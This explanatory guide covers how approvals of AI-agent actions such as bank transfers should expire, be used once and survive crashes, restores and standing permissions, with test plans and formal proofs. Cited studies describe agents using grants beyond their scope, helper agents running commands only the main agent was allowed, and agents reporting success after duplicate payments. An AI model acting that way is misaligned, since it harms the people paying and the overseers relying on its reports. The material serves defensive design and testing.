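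For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to refuse an action if its review times out or becomes unavailable, but developers have to supply the timeout themselves. Temporal's example includes a timeout that survives a crash, and the agent cancels the action if nobody approves it in time. This timeout limits how long the person has to respond, but not how long an approval stays valid once given.

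Google's *Resume stopped agents* is the most explicit about repeated execution. If an agent finishes tools A and B and then fails during tool C, ADK reloads the results of A and B and runs C again. If C is the transfer and the bank paid just before the failure, running C again pays the supplier twice. Google warns that tools run at least once and may run more than once when a workflow resumes, and tells developers to build duplicate checks into tools for things like purchases. ADK can't do this for them because its log shows only that C returned no result.

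The answer also has to reach the right run. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes an experimental feature that requires each answer to include the identifier of its question. If the agent also uses ADK's resume feature, the answer must include the identifier of the original run, or ADK starts a new run with that answer. Google lists two session services that don't support confirmations, its database service and its Vertex AI cloud service. This matters when choosing where to store a run that may need to wait over a weekend for approval.

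Durable workflows in Microsoft's Agent Framework save progress after every step, so finished agents don't run again after a restart (Microsoft, 2026). An approval arrives at a web address that contains the run's identifier. In Microsoft's expense example, the message includes the name of the approval step, a yes and a comment, but not the expense or its amount. The approval therefore identifies a step in a workflow run, and the developer has to tie it to a specific payment.

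Developers may also change the software during a long pause. OpenAI recommends saving a version marker with the run so that the application can resume it with matching code. Google doesn't support changing a stopped workflow before resuming it. Suppose the saved transfer has an amount of 50000, meaning cents, and a new release reads it as dollars. The action digest would still match, but the tool would send $50,000 instead of $500. Including the tool's version in the digest would make the old approval fail.

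### Moving the approval out of the run

To fix this, the developer keeps the approval record outside the saved run, checks the approval's expiry time when the run resumes, and has the payment tool consume the approval.

The saved run then needs to contain only the approval's identifier. Restoring an old copy brings back the identifier, but the approving system's record still shows that the agent has used the approval. LangChain gives similar advice for workflows that store approvals in an outside system. The software should treat the answer that resumes the run only as a sign that the person has returned, and then look up the decision in that system.

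*Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes storing each approval in a ledger that software can add to but not rewrite, and checking the approval just before any irreversible action. The paper also explains why the check belongs with the login credentials. When a person approves and merges a code change on GitHub, their own login usually ties the approval to the merge. But if an agent holds the credentials and the person reviews the change elsewhere, the agent could merge without approval. The firm should therefore keep the bank credentials in the transfer tool, which should not use them without a valid approval record.

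Restoring a checkpoint cannot bypass the approval check if the transfer tool itself consumes the approval immediately before contacting the bank. If one step consumes the approval when the run resumes and a later step makes the payment, the framework may save a checkpoint between them. That checkpoint would contain an instruction to go ahead, so restoring it would repeat the payment without checking the approval record again.

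*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a working approval system for electricity grid control rooms. The system ties each single-use approval token to a user, a session, a tool and the tool's details, and gives it an expiry time. All worker processes share one token store and consume each token there in a single indivisible step. The system logs when a token is used and when the action is completed as separate events, which helps an operator find approvals that an agent used without finishing the action.

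Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, suggests labelling each action with the tool call's identifier and refusing to run the same one twice. That works if the restored checkpoint already contains the call. If the checkpoint was saved before the model wrote the call, the model writes a new one with a new identifier, and the tool receives what looks like a new payment. An identifier that the firm assigns to each planned payment before the run starts stays the same after both kinds of rollback.

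### A run paused on Friday and resumed on Monday

Suppose the manager approves the $500 transfer at 16:50 on Friday, and the approval lasts 15 minutes. The server goes down at 16:51, after the framework has saved the approved run but before the transfer tool starts. The table compares storing the approval as a flag in the saved run with storing it in a separate record.

| Time | Event | Approval kept in the run | Approval kept outside the run |
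|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 17:05 | The 15 minutes end | Nothing changes | The record expires |
| Monday 08:30 | The server restarts and loads the run | Pays $500 on Friday's approval | Refuses, rereads the invoice and asks the manager again |
| Monday 09:10 | The manager answers the new request | No request was sent | Stores a new approval, valid until 09:25 |
| Monday 09:11 | The transfer tool runs | Already paid | Consumes the new approval and pays $500 |
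| Monday 09:20 | A later step fails, and an engineer restores a copy from just before the payment | Pays another $500 | Finds the approval used and returns the earlier receipt |

The firm pays $1,000 with the flag and $500 with the separate record. Expiry prevents the payment at 08:30 on Monday, when the manager's information is more than two days old. At 09:20 the new approval is still valid for another five minutes, so expiry can't prevent the duplicate payment, but the separate record of the approval's use does.

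At 09:20, the tool has to return the earlier receipt, not just an error. The restored run has no record of the payment, so an agent that gets only an error may ask the manager for a new approval. With the receipt, the agent can continue to the step that failed. If there is no receipt, the tool has to look up the first attempt.

The separate record of used approvals helps only if it doesn't roll back with the run. One database can hold both as long as engineers restore only individual runs, but restoring the whole database from a backup makes approvals used since that backup usable again. After a full restore, the firm should cancel every outstanding approval issued before the restore and compare recent payments with the bank's list before letting any agent resume.

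## Standing permissions and how to limit them

Every approval discussed so far covers a stated number of actions, usually one. Someone who has approved the same supplier's bill ten weeks in a row, or the same test command ten times in a morning, may prefer to approve it once and not be asked again. A standing permission allows this but gives up most of the protection that single use and expiry provide. A developer can keep much of the convenience at far less risk by limiting the permission and reviewing it periodically.

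### Why people stop wanting to be asked

Narrow permissions don't always reduce how often an agent interrupts people with questions. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes writing more than 80 narrow rules for Claude Code, a coding agent, and spending a week adjusting their punctuation. The agent kept joining several commands in one line and the prompts continued, so the developer replaced the rules with a broad allowance. This is one person's experience, but it shows how fiddly permissions can lead people to grant ones that are too broad.

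Approval prompts also use up the approver's attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt made the approver more likely to say yes to the next one. Under the central assumptions, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the software asked about every action and in 62% when it never asked. Asking only about amounts and new payees gave 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that this looser policy allowed without asking. The ranking of the policies changed with how quickly the approver was assumed to tire, and that rate was a guess. The result supports cutting prompts only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions.

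Users can also reduce approval prompts without granting a standing permission. OpenAI advises users of its coding agent, Codex, to adjust the sandbox first if they get too many routine requests. The sandbox is the restricted area in which the agent can work without asking. If an agent can run tests where they can't reach the network or anybody else's files, nobody needs to grant it permission to run them. This doesn't help with payments, which have to reach systems outside the sandbox.

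### From one action to "always"

| Permission covers | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The person sees every detail, and the facts are fresh | Many prompts for repetitive work |
| One session | Suits a burst of similar actions in one task, and ends without anybody having to remember it | A session may last ten minutes or several weeks |
| A fixed number of uses | The person can work out the largest possible loss beforehand | The software has to keep a reliable count |
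| Always | No further prompts, which suits harmless actions that recur for years | Stays in force after the reason for it has gone |

"Always allow" is reasonable for an action that would do little damage even at the wrong moment, such as listing the files in a project. For an irreversible deletion, only the first row is suitable. Most of the difficult cases are in between, and for these a fixed number of uses is usually best, but coding agents' prompts tend to leave that option out.

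### How coding agents store lasting permissions

When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the user can allow the command once, stop being asked about commands that begin the same way, let a reviewing model make later decisions, or refuse. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the second choice saves a rule in a settings file at the root of the project's code repository. The rule then applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. Approvals for editing files, by contrast, end with the session.

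Codex has a similar pair of choices. According to OpenAI, when a user adds a command to the allowed list, Codex writes a rule to a file in the user's own folder so that future runs can skip the prompt. A third-party guide hosted by Mintlify also describes an option that approves identical operations until the user restarts Codex.

| Permission | What it covers | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, saved command | Commands that match the rule, in one repository | When somebody removes it |
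| Claude Code, file edits | Edits in the current session | When the session ends |
| Codex, accept for session | Identical operations | When Codex restarts |
| Codex, saved command | Commands that begin with the saved words | When somebody removes it |
| OpenClaw, "allow always" | The same arguments in the same working directory | No expiry reported |

Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an earlier version of the guide, says a saved command rule lasts "permanently per project directory and command". The OpenClaw entry comes from the static review in *Approve What, Exactly?*, which found OpenClaw's matching fairly strict. The review's remaining concern was that OpenClaw compares the parsed arguments with the stored permission instead of checking a signed digest.

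The products differ in how widely a careless approval can apply. Claude Code's rule stays within one repository, whereas a Codex rule in the user's folder isn't tied to the project where Codex asked for approval. Codex may also suggest which opening words of a command to allow, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully. A rule for `cargo test` allows one kind of test, but a rule for `python` allows any Python program. As a safeguard, Claude Code offers a lasting option only when the prompt can show everything that option would allow.

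Many Claude Code users now see fewer of these prompts because terminal sessions in recent versions normally start in auto mode. In this mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in place of the person. Saved rules still matter because an action that matches a narrow allow rule, such as the one for `npm test`, normally runs without review by either the person or the classifier.

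Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest permission rules, such as one that allows every command, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode. After months in auto mode, a user may not remember granting such a rule. If they switch back to manual approval, probably because they want more control, the rule takes effect again.

### Does "always" include the next session?

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested whether coding agents carry out only what a person approved, using Claude Code 2.1.197 on ordinary tasks with no attacker. One experiment concerned permission that outlives its session. In all 20 runs, the agent used a saved rule to read files and did not ask again. Claude Code's persistent rules contained no session identifier, so the software could not distinguish the session that obtained the permission from a later one.

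The "20 out of 20" result is narrower evidence than it looks. The test setup wrote the rule into the settings file beforehand to simulate a decision from an earlier session, but no such session took place. The runs also weren't fully independent, because summaries of previous sessions leaked into them. The study covers one product and one model, and the paper is a working draft dated September 2026. However, Anthropic states in its own guide that saved rules apply to future sessions, so this central fact doesn't depend on the number of runs.

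Whether this is a fault depends on what the person meant. A user who picks "don't ask again" has chosen an approval that outlasts the session, and asking again the next morning would override that choice. Wang accepts that a person could authorize future sessions in advance, and describes the one-session limit as a research stipulation rather than a consequence of Claude Code's approval screen.

Agreeing not to be asked again is different from agreeing to every later purpose. For example, a developer may approve a standing rule that lets an agent read files while it fixes a spelling mistake. Three months later, the same rule lets an agent read customer records for a task that somebody else wrote. The developer might well have agreed to that too, but nobody can tell from a stored rule that contains only a command pattern.

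The first argument is right about what the button means, and reuse in a later session isn't a malfunction. The second is a good reason to record more when the person presses the button. The software should store who gave the permission, when, for what task and until what date. It should also offer "for this session" and "for 30 days" beside "always", so that the person chooses how long the permission lasts.

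Tying every permission to its session would go too far. Wang built a defence that adds the session, the agent's identity and an expiry time to each permission. It blocked all 20 cross-session uses in replays of the recorded runs, and it also refused every cross-session use in three live runs. But none of those live sessions finished its task, and Wang didn't test whether the defence could admit a later session that the user wanted to allow.

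The same study found two other problems that matter for lasting permissions:

- **Helper agents.** In 18 of 19 runs, a helper agent ran a command for which only the main agent had permission. The new defence stopped this, because it checked which agent was asking. A standing permission should name the agent that may use it and state whether helpers may use it too.
- **Effects that the command doesn't mention.** A rule allowed the project's tests, and in all 20 runs the test program read a file that the rule didn't name. In another experiment, 9 of 20 runs saved a change that the user hadn't meant to include, because the project was set up to add all changed files automatically. The defence made almost no difference to either result, since in nearly every case the agent ran exactly the command that the rule allowed.

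The second problem grows with time. `npm test` depends on files in the project, so anybody who edits those files changes what the old permission allows. Comparing the files with how they were when the permission was granted would catch later edits. It wouldn't have helped in Wang's experiments, where the unexpected behaviour was there from the start. Wang concludes that somebody has to examine what the command will do before allowing it. For commands, a sandbox limits the damage better than a carefully worded rule. A bank transfer is easier to limit, because its effect depends mostly on details that the permission can specify.

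### A grant with limits

ASU, the approval gateway from *Approve What, Exactly?*, offers an "allow similar" checkbox beside the ordinary approval option. If the person ticks it, the gateway builds a grant from the action on the screen, and the agent does not write any of its terms. The person's passkey signs the grant together with the approval.

The grant fixes every detail of the approved action except the amount, which may vary up to a cap, and free text, which may vary up to a maximum length. Recipients, accounts, file locations and web addresses can never vary. Each grant has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time, and it works for only one tool in one session.

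Suppose the firm's supplier now sends a bill every Monday for between $400 and $500. On Monday 7 December the finance manager approves the first payment and ticks the box. The grant could contain these terms:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool | Bank transfer |
| Payee account | 40017, fixed |
| Currency | US dollars, fixed |
| Amount | At most $500 per payment |
| Invoice reference | Any text of up to 12 characters |
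| Number of payments | 4, including the first |
| Total | At most $1,800 |
| Expiry time | Monday 28 December, 17:00 |
| Session | Run 91 of the bill-paying agent |

The worst-case loss is the smaller of two figures, the number of payments times the cap on each, and the total:

min(4 × $500, $1,800) = $1,800

A permanent rule allowing transfers of up to $500 to a supplier's account limits each payment but not the total. An agent stuck in a loop that paid once a minute would send $30,000 in an hour. The firm would at least know whom to ask for the money back, because it could go only to the supplier. If the rule allowed transfers to anyone, the firm could lose everything in its account.

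The figure of $1,800 holds only if the developer settles several details correctly.

If the count starts after the payment on the screen, the agent can make five payments, and the worst case rises to $500 + $1,800 = $2,300. The approval screen should show the total, including the payment the manager is about to approve.

The invoice reference has to vary because each bill has a new number, so the agent can pay one invoice twice and stay within the grant. The payment tool should check that the reference belongs to an open invoice for the same amount, and refuse a second payment for it. ASU's formal proof covers the number of uses and the cap on the amount but not free text, so the developer has to add this check.

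**Timing.** Nothing in the table stops the agent from making all four payments on the first morning. ASU's packaged policy separately limits the pace: once a user's agents have taken five actions with consequences, or moved $200, within ten minutes, the next step needs a fresh approval that no grant can replace. The firm would have to raise the $200 limit because each of its bills is larger. With a limit of $600, the gateway would stop a second full payment within ten minutes of the first, but the agent could still make all four in little over half an hour. It is better to give each payment its own slot that opens on its Monday and closes that evening. If the supplier stops delivering on 8 December and the manager notices on the 16th, the firm will have lost one payment of at most $500.

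**Overlapping grants.** If the manager ticks the box again the following Monday and the system creates a second grant, the two grants together allow up to $3,600. A new grant for the same tool and payee should replace the old one.

**Uncertain payments.** As with AP2's budgets, the caps need a stored running total, and a payment with an unknown outcome counts towards it.

ASU's session limit works here if run 91 starts on 7 December, pauses between payments and ends after the fourth. But many firms would start a new run every Monday, and a grant tied to run 91 would not work after the first week. The grant could name the scheduled bill-paying job instead, as long as the approving system itself checks which job started the run. This is less protective, because any of the four runs could then use the grant if it malfunctioned, but the worst case is still $1,800.

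Even a well-written grant may not be worthwhile for payments like these. At the $2 per question assumed earlier, it saves the manager $6 in December but lets the agent pay up to $1,400 without anyone looking at the bill. Grants make more sense for small actions that an agent repeats many times a day.

### The cost of a careless yes

*Approve What, Exactly?* tested whether an agent could use a grant beyond its intended scope. The user had allowed similar status emails, and the agent then tried to send one to a new recipient. This succeeded every time when approvals weren't tied to an exact action. ASU ties each approval to an exact action, so the outcome depended on how the approver behaved. The researchers compared ASU with a version that showed the same details but offered no grant.

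| Simulated approver | No grant offered | Grant offered |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive but fallible | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Careless | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Each number is the share of runs in which the attack succeeded. The attentive approver checked the main details of each request but sometimes missed a changed recipient. Offering a grant removed those failures. The careless approver said yes to 30% of requests without reading them, and offering a grant more than doubled the attack's success rate. The paper's explanation is that one careless yes to a grant also approves everything the agent later does under it.

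Both approvers were short programs rather than people, and the researchers chose the chance that each would miss something. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the attentive approver's improvement amounts to four runs. The table therefore can't show whether a firm's own staff would do better with or without grants.

The explanation for the careless approver is convincing even without the numbers, because a grant applies one decision to every payment it covers. If the manager checked the account number properly on 7 December, the three later payments benefit from that check, but if the manager was on the phone and tapped yes without checking, all four payments go to whatever account was on the screen.

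Developers can make careless grants less likely. They should never tick the box in advance, and they should show the consequence in money, such as "up to 4 payments, $1,800 in total, until 28 December". A separate confirmation for the grant is also sensible, since it adds an interruption only when people are about to avoid later ones. None of these experiments measured whether these steps change what people notice, and it would be worth testing them with real approvers.

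### Reviewing and ending permissions

An expiry time forces a review, because somebody has to decide whether to grant the permission again. Permissions that don't expire need scheduled reviews. Once a month is a reasonable start for any permission that lets an agent spend money or delete data.

The system should list every permission, showing what it allows, who gave it, when, and how much of its budget is left. In Claude Code, the `/permissions` command lists all the rules and the file each one comes from. Codex reads rules from several places when it starts, including the user's folder, the project and any team configuration, so a reviewer has to check all of them.

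Users should be able to see when each standing permission was last used, because one that has gone unused for months is probably no longer needed. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes optional logging in Codex, off by default, that records each approval decision and whether it came from the configuration or the user. A reviewer can match the decisions that came from the configuration to the saved rules, which helps show when each rule was last used. For sessions in which a second model reviews requests, Codex also keeps transcripts that the user can search. A developer building a new system should store the date of last use with each permission.

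A standing permission should end after it has gone unused for a set period, which should be longer than the normal gap between uses. Sixty days suits a weekly payment but would end the permission for a quarterly one too early. Ending a permission by mistake does little harm, because the agent can still ask for approval the next time it needs to act.

When the firm changes its payment policy, or the person who gave a permission changes jobs, the system should suspend the permission until somebody with current authority confirms it. That person should see the permission's terms and recent uses before confirming it. If the permission records the policy version and the approver, as a single approval does, the software can suspend it without waiting for the monthly review.

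A review of the firm's permissions might look like this:

| Permission | Given by | Last used | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests in the accounts project, no expiry | Developer | Yesterday | Keep, and add an expiry time |
| Pay the supplier up to $500, four times | Finance manager | Monday | Leave until it expires |
| Delete old export files, no expiry | Developer | Five months ago | End now |
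| Email any customer, no expiry | Office manager, who has since left | Last week | Suspend, and ask the successor for a narrower one |

The last row is the most urgent case, even though the permission is used regularly. Reviewing only unused permissions would have left it in place.

A reviewer should end a permission by deleting it, not just by telling the agent to stop. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second model treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Claude Code limits permission given in conversation to one action unless the user grants it as standing.

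In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides any allow rule, so adding one is a good emergency measure. It doesn't fully replace deleting the allow rule, because deny rules match the text of a command, and a forgotten allow rule may still cover a different wording that runs the same program. An organization can go further and make its centrally managed settings the only source of permission rules, which disables every "don't ask again" approval its developers have saved.

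Deleting a rule also has to take effect in agents that are already running. Claude Code stops using a deleted rule from the agent's next tool call. Codex reads its rule files at startup, so an open session may keep using a deleted rule until somebody restarts it.

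## Testing expiry and single use

Faults in expiry and single use rarely show up in ordinary work. An agent that pays each bill once, a few seconds after the manager approves it, behaves the same whether or not the software enforces either limit. An assessor has to create unusual cases, such as late or repeated payments, and then check what happened at the bank.

### A test plan

The plan uses the firm's $500 transfer, which the finance manager approves at 09:00 with an expiry time of 09:15 and a use budget of one. The assessor needs a copy of the live system with the same number of workers, a clock they can set, and a test bank that lists every transfer it makes. Each row starts with a new approval unless otherwise noted.

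| Action | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Present the approval at 09:01 | One transfer | The system refuses valid approvals, so the refusals below prove nothing |
| Present the same approval again at 09:02 | Refusal or the earlier receipt, and still one transfer | The system doesn't record that the agent has used the approval |
| Have eight workers present one approval at the same moment | One transfer | Checking and marking are separate steps |
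| Present an unused approval at 09:14:59 | One transfer | The deadline comes early, or two clocks disagree |
| Present an unused approval at 09:15:00, or just after any clock leeway ends | Refusal | The system doesn't check expiry at the time of use |
| Set the checker's clock ten minutes slow and present the approval at 09:20 | The system detects the wrong clock and pays nothing | Approvals last ten minutes longer than their records state |
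| Present run 88's approval from run 89, then from run 88 | Refusal, then one transfer | Other runs can use the approval, or a failed attempt uses it up |
| Revoke the approval, then present it | Refusal | The checker reads an old copy of the record |
| Cancel the invoice but leave the approval in force | Refusal | The system checks the approval but not the facts behind it |
| Use the approval at 09:01, restore the database from 09:00:30 and present it again | Refusal | Restoring a backup makes used approvals usable |
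| Let the bank pay, block its reply and let the agent continue | One transfer | The agent can get a fresh token, or the bank ignores the idempotency key |
| After 09:15, submit a new request for the same transfer and present the old approval with it | Refusal, and the new request waits for the manager | The system accepts any earlier yes to the same action |
| Present the approval with a transfer of $5,000 | Refusal, or the stored $500 transfer | The approval isn't tied to the exact action |

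Any second transfer is a failure, however quickly it follows the first. The 30-second allowance from the discussion of Heenan's complaint is too lenient for payments. Payments need the standard described by a participant in *The read only spec should not contain 'if possible' in section 5.2.2*, where a test suite fails a server for any reuse.

The row with the new request adapts a rule for codes that people receive on a separate device. *2.7.3 Out of band authentication requests are usable once*, from a checklist by the software security nonprofit OWASP, requires such a code to work only once and only for its original request. The new request for the $500 has a later deadline, so if the software attaches the manager's old answer to it, the expired decision becomes valid again without the manager seeing anything.

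### Getting reliable results

One clean run of the simultaneous test proves little. OWASP's *Testing for Race Conditions*, an older guide, warns that server load and network delay affect whether a race condition appears. If two workers collide in one attempt out of a hundred, 50 attempts have a 60% chance of missing the fault and 300 attempts still have a 5% chance. It is more reliable to add a pause to the test version just before it consumes the approval, so that all eight workers pass the earlier checks before any continues.

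A test on a single server can also miss faults. Micro Focus' *NetIQ Access manager NIDP server returns* (2017), a support note, describes a login server that rejected codes as "invalid or already used". The error appeared only when several servers shared the work.

The replay experiment in *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) is a good model for arranging the attempts. It starts with ten ordinary requests for comparison, repeats one request ten times in a row, sends that request 20 times from five workers in parallel, and ends with a group of almost identical requests. In the firm's test, the last group should include two genuine $500 deposits with separate approvals, because both should go through.

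The assessor has to repeat the tests on every route to the bank and with every accepted way of writing a token. *Chai* (2026), which used AI agents to look for misused cryptography, found an identity service where one login route recorded used messages and another did not. The second route rejected altered messages but accepted the same signed message repeatedly, so a tester who tried only altered messages would have passed it. Another system refused a revoked token in its usual form but accepted it in an equivalent form. Looking up the token by an identifier in its decoded contents, instead of by its text, fixes this.

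Revoking the approval and cancelling the invoice need separate tests. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes software that correctly blocked file changes after somebody cancelled or rejected them. But in a live run, one session updated a file while another session's change to it was awaiting approval. The approved change then overwrote the newer version because the software didn't check whether the file had changed. In 300 scripted cases, all 160 outdated approvals overwrote newer work when the software didn't check the file's version. With the check, none did, and all 140 valid approvals still worked.

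Checking only the file or invoice can miss that an approval has been replaced. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a newer approval replaces an old one, but the support ticket stays the same. A check of the ticket's version therefore passes, even though the old approval is no longer valid.

An irrelevant change, such as a new phone number for the supplier, should not invalidate the approval. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compared two ways of checking approvals, one using a fingerprint of the whole system state and the other using a fingerprint of only the facts behind the decision. Both caught all 15 stale approvals in a scripted set. In a separate stress test, the whole-state version triggered 74 fresh reviews and wrongly invalidated five approvals, while the narrower version did neither. The researchers wrote the rules and the cases, so these counts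 don't predict how many extra prompts a real firm would see.

The assessor also has to test how long standing permissions last and what they cover. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) keeps the stored permission unchanged, varies one detail of the action at a time, and then repeats a matching action after events such as the end of a session. The firm can compare the results with what its approval screen showed the manager.

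### Counting transfers at the bank

The result of each test is the number of transfers on the bank's own list. The agent's report is poor evidence, because agents in Li's experiments usually reported success even after a duplicate transfer.

A tool's success message is also weak evidence that an approved action was carried out correctly. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into 12 business tasks, such as leaving out a change or making it twice. Undoing the work whenever a tool reported an error caught none of the 117 runs that ended with the wrong data, while comparing the data with the approved result before saving it caught all of them. Counting calls would also have been misleading, since 27 of the 36 runs with a repeated call still ended with the right data.

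The approval log can't settle the question alone, but comparing it with the bank's list helps to locate a fault:

| Transfers at the bank | Uses in all approval records for the decision | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The system worked |
| 2 | 1 | Two workers passed the check together, or the bank acted on a retry |
| 2 | 2 | One decision received a second approval record |
| 0 | 1 | The software stopped after consuming the approval |
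| 1 | 0 | The payment took a route that skips the approval check |

An assessor who read only the log would pass the second and fourth rows. Xu and colleagues saw the result in the second row in their crash tests when the receiving service ignored the idempotency key. The result in the fourth row is safe, but the supplier still hasn't been paid, so the system has to alert someone.

The assessor should also wait before counting, in case a queued request goes through late.

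### What the Tamarin proof adds

Tests cover only the sequences of events that somebody runs. Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, covers every sequence that a model of the protocol allows, with any number of sessions. The user writes the protocol's steps as rules and states the properties the protocol should have. Tamarin then searches for a proof of each property or an attack that violates it.

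*Approve What, Exactly?* used Tamarin on ASU, its approval gateway. The agent in the model is hostile. It chooses every tool call, sees everything the gateway returns and every signature from the phone, and can send the gateway any message. Some of the proofs also assume that:

- the person decides from the gateway's description and not from the agent's;
- only the phone's owner can register the first key;
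- the page shows the same action that the phone signs.

The single-use proof needs none of these assumptions. Each approval identifier leads to at most one execution, even if the agent deceives the person or the page is dishonest. Tamarin also proved, without these assumptions, that a grant for similar actions can't exceed its maximum number of uses. A gateway that never paid anything would satisfy both limits, so the researchers checked that payments can happen in the model, much as the first row of the test plan does.

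Removing the step that consumes the approval broke single use but none of the other main properties. So an assessor who finds strong signatures in a product must still check for that step.

The proof is narrower than "single use" may suggest. The researchers left nonces and expiry out of the model because each approval has a fresh identifier that takes their place, so the proof doesn't cover stale approvals. If the $500 payment stalls on Monday and goes through on Thursday, it still counts as one execution for one identifier, and no rule in the model forbids it.

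The proof also counts executions per identifier, so it doesn't rule out two payments if one decision gets two identifiers. Each rule in a Tamarin model runs as one indivisible step, so the model can't show that a programmer has split the check into two steps. The test with eight workers is still needed to find that mistake.

Formal work can cover stale approvals if the model includes the relevant state. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* does this for the replaced approval on the support ticket. *PACE* (2026), a system that controls agents' tool calls, has a written proof that it rejects a certificate based on an outdated state and accepts each valid one only once. The proof also shows that if the log has no dispatch entry after a crash, the system sent nothing. One of its eight assumptions is that accepting a certificate is indivisible, so that step again needs testing in the real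 software.

### One use of the wrong action

A system can enforce single use and still pay the wrong person. The researchers also modelled an "unbound" design, in which the person approves a run or session instead of an exact action. Suppose the manager approves the bill-paying run, expecting it to send $500 to the supplier. The agent uses the approval once, to send $5,000 to a stranger. There was one approval and one execution, so the single-use property holds.

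| Model | Runs only the approved action | At most one execution per approval |
|---|---|---|
| ASU | Proved | Proved |
| ASU without the consuming step | Proved | Broken |
| Unbound approval | Broken | Proved |

The test plan therefore includes a $5,000 transfer, although changing the amount is unrelated to expiry or reuse. A product could pass every other test and still let the agent choose which payment to make with its single-use approval.

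### The replay trials

The researchers also tested nine approval designs as versions of one gateway. Every trial started a new gateway, with software standing in for the phone and its passkey. They judged success from a simulated record of payments and other effects, never from the agent's report. The tests included 28 attack scenarios and 27,108 trials in all.

In the replay scenario, the agent tries to run an $80 payment twice by reusing the approval. This succeeded in every trial against the unbound design, but never against ASU or any other design that ties approval to the action.

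Five short programs simulated the approver. Three were the attentive, careless and tiring approvers described earlier. The attentive one, for example, had a 20% chance of overlooking a different name before the @ in an email address. The fourth compared the whole approval screen with what the task required, which is more than any person would do. The fifth, a trusting approver, accepted the agent's description as true whenever the screen showed one.

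The replay figures come from 20 trials of each design with the attentive approver. The approver's assumed error rates have little effect on these figures, because the second payment comes after the approver has answered and depends only on whether the gateway accepts the approval again.

The unbound design in the trials lacks both single use and the tie to an exact action, so it is weaker than the one in the Tamarin model, which consumes each approval. The trials therefore don't show that tying an approval to an action prevents replay. The proof with the consuming step removed shows that the tie alone doesn't prevent it.

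The replay scenario also tests only an ordinary second use, not one that follows a lost reply or a restored backup. It covers one row of the test plan, so a developer who adopts ASU still has to run the others.

### What to record in operation

After launch, the firm can learn a lot from four measures: refused replays, expired approvals, the age of each approval when the agent uses it, and the time from request to answer. The system needs to log every attempt to use an approval, including refused ones. *Loopjacking* (2026) recommends recording the approved action, the action about to run, the decision and the effect together in an audit record. Surapani and colleagues list other useful details, including the approval time, the last policy check, the number of executions and whether anyone has revoked the approval.

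The log should give the exact reason for each refusal. *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for refresh tokens, calls for services to give callers one generic refusal and keep the specific reason in their own logs, so that the refusal doesn't help a stranger who is testing stolen tokens. The firm's own agent may benefit from the specific reason, because agents in Xu and colleagues' tests recovered better when given the reason for a refusal. The approving system can give the reason to a caller that has proved its identity and a generic answer to everyone else.

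| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Replays from the same run within seconds | Lost replies or impatient retries | Return the earlier receipt and look for network faults |
| Replays from another run or service | A copied token or a badly routed job | Stop related actions and investigate |
| Refused replays fall to zero | The network has improved, or detection has stopped | Present a used test approval |
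| Many expiries just after the limit | The approval lifetime is slightly too short, or a queue is slow | Find the delay before changing the lifetime |
| Expiries hours or days late | Stalled runs | Keep the lifetime and repair the runs |
| Most answers come within two seconds | People may be approving without reading | Reduce routine prompts and check a sample |
| Many answers come just before the response window closes | Requests reach people late, or too few approvers are available | Send reminders earlier or add a backup |

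Refused replays are often accidental. Developers at OpenID discussed relaxing single use for some login links because a person who reloads a page sends the same link twice. A complete absence of refusals can be more worrying, because it may mean that reuse detection has stopped working. *NEBULA* warns that deleting the records of used tokens too early silently disables this detection. The firm should therefore resubmit a used test approval every week and confirm that the system refuses it.

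### Reading expiries and ages

Suppose the system refuses 12 expired approvals in a quarter. Nine arrived less than two minutes after the 15-minute limit, and three arrived the next day or later. Expiry is meant to stop approvals like those three. The other nine suggest that the agent's normal work sometimes takes slightly longer than the approval lasts, perhaps because many payments join the queue at 09:00.

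OpenID's *lower limit on request_uri lifetime in FAPI2 may be too short* raises a similar problem. It objects to a rule that let login links expire after only five seconds, because honest users with slow phone connections would fail to log in.

If the firm can't shorten the queue, it can estimate the cost of a 20-minute lifetime. With one relevant change every 190 days, as in the earlier example, the extra five minutes add about one cent of expected loss to a $500 payment that uses them all. Asking the manager again costs $2, so the longer lifetime is worthwhile. Extending every approval to a day or more to cover the three payments that were a day late would not be.

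This comparison requires a log of when, if ever, the agent presented each expired approval. If the log marks approvals only as "expired", a payment that was ten seconds late looks the same as one the agent abandoned.

Shraga and colleagues found that age at use is only a loose guide to whether the facts have changed. The firm should therefore examine ages separately for each kind of action and compare them with the results of the checks just before payment.

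These figures also give a better estimate of the rate of change. Suppose 1,000 approvals wait an average of ten minutes, and the checks find two cases where an invoice was cancelled or an account changed after the manager approved the payment. The total waiting time is 10,000 minutes, or about seven days, which gives about one relevant change per 3.5 days of waiting. The earlier rule then gives a lifetime of about 20 minutes. Two changes are too few for a precise estimate, and the log contains only changes that the checks can detect, but a rough figure from the firm's own payments is still better than a default copied from another product.

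The firm has to consider the time from request to answer alongside the number of prompts. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many prompts encourage broad "remember my approval" permissions. If the firm shortens its approval lifetime, and the typical answer time then falls from 40 seconds to three while standing permissions increase, the change has probably made the payments less safe.
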